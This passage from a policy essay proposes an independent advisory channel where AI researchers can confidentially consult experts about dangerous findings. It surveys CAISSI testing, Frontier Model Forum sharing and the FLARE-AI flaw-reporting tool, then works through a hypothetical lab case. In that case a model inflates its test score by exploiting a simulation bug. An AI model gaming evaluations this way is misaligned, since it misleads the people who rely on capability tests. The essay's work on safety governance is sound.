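The government has built parts of such a channel, but no single office coordinates them. The US AI Safety Institute, one of the offices the designers considered as coordinator, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Its evaluations focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

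In May 2026 the center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do. Specialists from several agencies give feedback through a task force, which resembles the working groups in the 2024 plan. All of this depends on agreements with companies, and CAISSI lists no service for an individual researcher who wants an opinion.

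Other parts of the government deal with software flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). But Geller reported in October that CISA, the 2024 plan's proposed lead on cyberattacks, was missing from a later White House AI task force (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

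The companies have their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they support. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told Congress that the members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The last category covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or acting autonomously. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared such information and used it to improve their safeguards.

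This is hard to judge from outside. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see how the Forum would enforce it. A company can use the agreement to warn its competitors, but an engineer would first have to persuade the company that a warning was needed. In a brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that a developer may also tell the government about a novel capability, and calls for clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

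FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that appeared as a demonstration in July 2026, is open to individuals. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems and found that only three let people report anonymously. Researchers often didn't know where to send a report. Someone whose discovery affected many models had to file the same report repeatedly, which could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

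Users of FLARE-AI's form first say whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must report to the proper authorities instead. They then answer as few as six questions, download a report and choose which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. For now, the tool can send reports to only a few organisations.

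FLARE-AI accepts reports of almost any flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define as something that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other harmful effects. A training method that works exactly as its inventors hoped would be an odd thing to report as a flaw. FLARE-AI also has no experts of its own to judge whether a fear is justified. But a consultation channel could adopt its practice of letting users write a whole report without FLARE-AI keeping a copy, and decide afterwards not to send it.

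### Three researchers and a cheaper dangerous skill

Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Wei work for an AI company and have changed the order in which a model practises long tasks. The company tests whether its models can break into a simulated power network. The change cut the cost of training a model to pass that test from $5 million to $500,000. Daniel wants to submit a paper to a conference in three weeks. The result frightens Ruth, and Wei suspects the test is broken.

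Their company has joined a consultation channel and agreed in writing that staff may describe confidential results to any adviser on a list. It has removed advisers who work for its competitors, and it won't learn which staff ask for advice. Without the written agreement, Ruth could ask only a general question, as she could through Third Opinion, and would have to guess how the answer applied to her results.

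Ruth contacts the channel alone. She doesn't need the others' permission, because if all three had to agree, any one of them could block the advice. She asks how much it would matter if the cost of training a model to attack power networks fell from millions of dollars to hundreds of thousands. She leaves out the method and the company's name.

A member of the channel's staff asks whether anyone has repeated the result, who knows about it, and whether anything will happen soon. The staff member then puts the general question to a specialist in power networks, who replies the next day that far more criminal groups could afford the lower price. If the specialist had known of a public tool that already did the same thing for less, the matter could have ended there, and nobody outside the company would have learned the method.

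**The pause.** The channel suggests that the three researchers wait 14 days before they submit the paper, tell anyone else about the method, or use it in a larger model. They can delay the paper themselves, but Ruth needs her manager's help to delay the larger model. She tells the manager only that there is an unresolved safety question.

The pause lapses after 14 days unless the researchers choose to renew it. It is short because other people may be close to the same idea. If another group finds the idea every 90 days on average, the chance that one does so is 14% within 14 days and about 86% within six months. A six-month pause would mostly hold back the people who had been careful enough to ask for advice.

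Ruth now describes the method to two advisers from the approved list, an expert on training and the power specialist. The channel has checked both for conflicts of interest, and they have promised not to use what they learn. They read her account on the channel's own computer and keep no notes. Each writes an opinion before seeing the other's, so that a confident colleague can't sway them.

The training expert finds that Wei was partly right. The model had learned to exploit a mistake in the simulation, and the real saving is about fourfold. The expert also estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level falls threefold each year anyway. On that assumption, a tenfold saving would bring the danger forward by about two years, and a fourfold saving by about 15 months:

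log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years, and log 4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.3 years

The researchers can't prevent cheap attacks on power networks forever, but they may be able to give the operators another 15 months to prepare.

**The answer.** The advisers could reach several conclusions, and each would lead to different advice.

| What the advisers conclude | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| The test is faulty, or the skill is already cheap | Carry on, and publish as usual |
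| The danger is real, but others will have the method within weeks | Warn the defenders now, since secrecy will achieve little |
| The danger is real and the defenders can use more time | Hold back the method, warn the defenders and set a date to reconsider |
| The danger is real and nobody can do much about it | Keep the method secret for as long as possible, and consider not using it |
| They disagree or cannot tell | Read both opinions, and run a safe test that might settle the matter |

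Here they recommend holding back the method and warning the operators. Ruth and Wei agree, but Daniel is unhappy because he thinks a rival will publish first and take the credit.

**Escalation with consent.** Ruth asks the channel to approach her company's head of safety without naming her. The company then tells CAISSI and the power operators what kind of attack to expect and roughly when. They don't need the training method, which is the most dangerous detail, so it stays with the five people who already know it.

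**Escalation without consent.** If Ruth had said no, the channel should normally have done nothing more. It needs an exception for emergencies, as ombudspersons have, but a narrow one that researchers can read before they call. For example, it could require good evidence that somebody is about to use a result to hurt people. If Daniel had offered the method to a criminal gang, the channel would have told the authorities as much as they needed to stop him.

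His conference paper would not meet that standard, although it could do more harm in the long run. This is uncomfortable, but a wider exception would give every worried author a reason not to call. Ruth can also tell her manager about the paper, and if the danger is large enough, she can report it under California's SB 53. The advisers' written opinion might then help show that she had reasonable cause for concern.

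### How often would the advisers be wrong?

Advisers will sometimes miss a real danger, and they will worry some people for nothing. Suppose a channel receives 200 questions a year, of which four concern real dangers. The advisers catch 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless results:

Real dangers flagged: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6

Harmless results flagged: 196 × 0.1 = 19.6

The advisers flag about 23 questions a year, and only three or four of those concern a real danger. They also miss about one real danger every two and a half years. Most flagged researchers would therefore have found nothing dangerous, even though the advisers are right 90% of the time. A flag should lead to a short pause and a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation or a permanent ban.

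A second team could help in two different ways. The table is based on the assumption that this team is as accurate as the first and that the two teams' mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Questions flagged each year | Real dangers among them | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 23 | 3.6 | One every 2.5 years |
| Two reviews, and both must see a danger | 5 | 3.2 | One every 16 months |
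| Two reviews, and either may flag the question | 41 | 4.0 | One every 25 years |

Requiring both teams to agree removes most of the false alarms, but it nearly doubles the number of missed dangers. Letting either team flag a question alone catches more dangers but raises more false alarms. It adds 18 flagged questions a year, which at two weeks each would delay researchers by 36 weeks in total. It also catches an extra 0.36 dangers a year, so each extra danger caught requires about 100 weeks of delay, plus the reviewers' work. That seems worthwhile if the danger is anything like an attack on a power network.

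The second team probably would not be that independent. If anyone with similar training would also miss half of the dangers that the first team misses, the channel would still miss a danger about every four and a half years. The second reviewers should therefore come from different fields, as with a second check on biosafety committees. It would make sense for them to look for dangers among the cleared questions. They could also help decide what to do about flagged questions, but not dismiss a case alone.

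These numbers are invented, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many real dangers there are. If only one of the 200 questions were dangerous, the advisers would still flag about 21, nearly all of them false alarms. The advisers' accuracy would also be hard to measure. Rechecking one in five cleared questions would find a missed danger about once every 14 years on average. The channel would learn more by slipping in made-up questions with known answers and counting how many the advisers got right.

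### Objections

Advice might reassure people who ought to stay worried. On the figures above, a question has a one in 50 chance of concerning a real danger before the review, and about one in 440 after a single team has cleared it. Most people who felt relieved would be right to. But in the rare case where the result was dangerous, a colleague with doubts might keep quiet because experts had cleared it. Advisers could reduce this risk by writing down what they assumed and what should make the researcher come back. Ruth's advisers, for instance, might ask to hear from her again if the saving grew in larger models.

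A researcher who dislikes the answer could also keep asking until somebody approves. As with the unilateralist's curse, the risk of a mistaken approval grows with each person asked. If five independent advisers each miss one danger in ten, a dangerous finding has a 41% chance of being approved by at least one of them. The channel could require people to disclose any earlier opinions and pass these to the next adviser, but this wouldn't catch an anonymous user who lied or went to a different service. However, someone determined to publish doesn't need an adviser's approval, and a person who honestly doubts the first answer should be able to get another.

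Spies and criminals would have good reason to break into a channel that stores descriptions of dangerous methods. Longpre and colleagues raise this problem for any central collection of unfixed flaws, and FLARE-AI avoids it by not storing reports. Advisers need to see some of the material, but they needn't keep it for long. A channel that hears 23 dangerous-sounding methods a year would hold about two at a time if it deleted each after 30 days, but 230 after ten years if it deleted none. Once the material is deleted, nobody can fully check whether the advice was good. The channel could allow at least a partial check by keeping the opinion and the general question while destroying the details of the method.

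A leak to a rival is more likely than a burglary, and harder to prove. An adviser who takes a job at a competitor can't forget Ruth's method. The channel could pay advisers not to work for AI developers for a year or two after they leave, but many good people would refuse. It could also tell only one adviser the method and have the other judge the danger. In Ruth's case, the power specialist probably didn't need to know how the training worked. Some risk would remain, and companies will compare it with the risk they already run when staff change jobs.

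Competition law could also be a problem, because rivals who agree not to use a better method could look like a cartel. In 2014 US regulators assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally break the law, but that assurance may not extend to information about capabilities, which is more commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum worked out the scope of its information-sharing agreement with its members' lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A channel that advises one team at a time should have much less trouble than one that asks several companies to hold back together, but asking regulators for a written opinion before an emergency would still be worthwhile.

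Finally, advisers with no power to stop the work may be ignored, and Ruth's advisers can do little if a company is determined to use the method. But she probably wouldn't have called them if they could have shut down her project, and the managers and officials who do have power would then have heard nothing from her. Advice works best on people who are unsure, and it can't replace a regulator. The biologists who gave up mirror cells were free to continue, though they had less money at stake than an AI company does.

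### Who should run it?

Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives dangerous information to be secure, technically competent, independent and able to act. An adviser needs the first three, but the ability to act may even be a drawback. Pilots preferred reporting to NASA over the FAA because the FAA could penalize them.

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | It has no product to sell and no power to punish | It has little legal protection and depends on donors |
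| Government body | It can handle classified information and reach other agencies | It may want to use or control what it hears |
| Industry body | The companies already share secrets through it | The advisers may work for rivals, and staff may not trust it |
| International body | It could serve researchers outside the United States | Governments may forbid the sharing of sensitive findings |

CAISI would be the obvious government host. It already tests unreleased models, and the law lets agencies withhold trade secrets in response to public records requests. If a model derived information about nuclear weapons design, describing it to a non-profit could be a crime, so some questions probably have to go to the government.

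But CAISSI is poorly placed to promise independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its assessments. According to two unnamed former officials, the White House recently asked the center's staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Closer ties to the president would not help a researcher who fears that officials might suppress a result or want it for themselves, though some people think such ties could bring the center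 more money and influence.

The Frontier Model Forum could probably start a channel soonest, since its members have already agreed to share some dangerous findings and could extend that agreement to individual staff. The channel would suit an engineer whose company wants outside advice, but would suit Ruth much less if she were worried about her own employer, which would be paying for it. It would also need to admit people from outside the Forum, such as researchers at xAI and in China.

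An international body could help those researchers, and it might be less tempted to put one country's interests first. IBBIS in Geneva already controls access to Microsoft's protein data for scientists abroad. But a Chinese engineer who described an unpublished method to a foreign adviser could face serious trouble at home, and an American one might break export rules. Separate national channels could instead share conclusions without the methods. Britain would be a sensible place to start one of the first, because its counterpart to CAISI has about eight times the budget.

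A non-profit seems the best choice for most questions. It can begin without a new law and hire people who don't want a government job, and it would have less reason than an intelligence agency to exploit a finding. It should have a few staff with security clearances and a known contact in government for the cases it can't hear. Courts could still demand its records, which is another reason to delete them quickly. Its money should come from several sources and be guaranteed for some years, so that neither a company nor a minister can punish it for unwelcome advice. At the cost per report in the 2024 plan, 200 questions a year would cost $1.6 million to $16 million.

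The channel couldn't do much good unless the companies agreed to it. Without their written permission, a non-profit can offer roughly what Third Opinion offers now, and Ruth could not have told the training expert about the method. Two or three companies could test the arrangement for a year with questions that are worrying but not disastrous. They would find out whether advisers can answer within two weeks and whether their own staff are willing to call.
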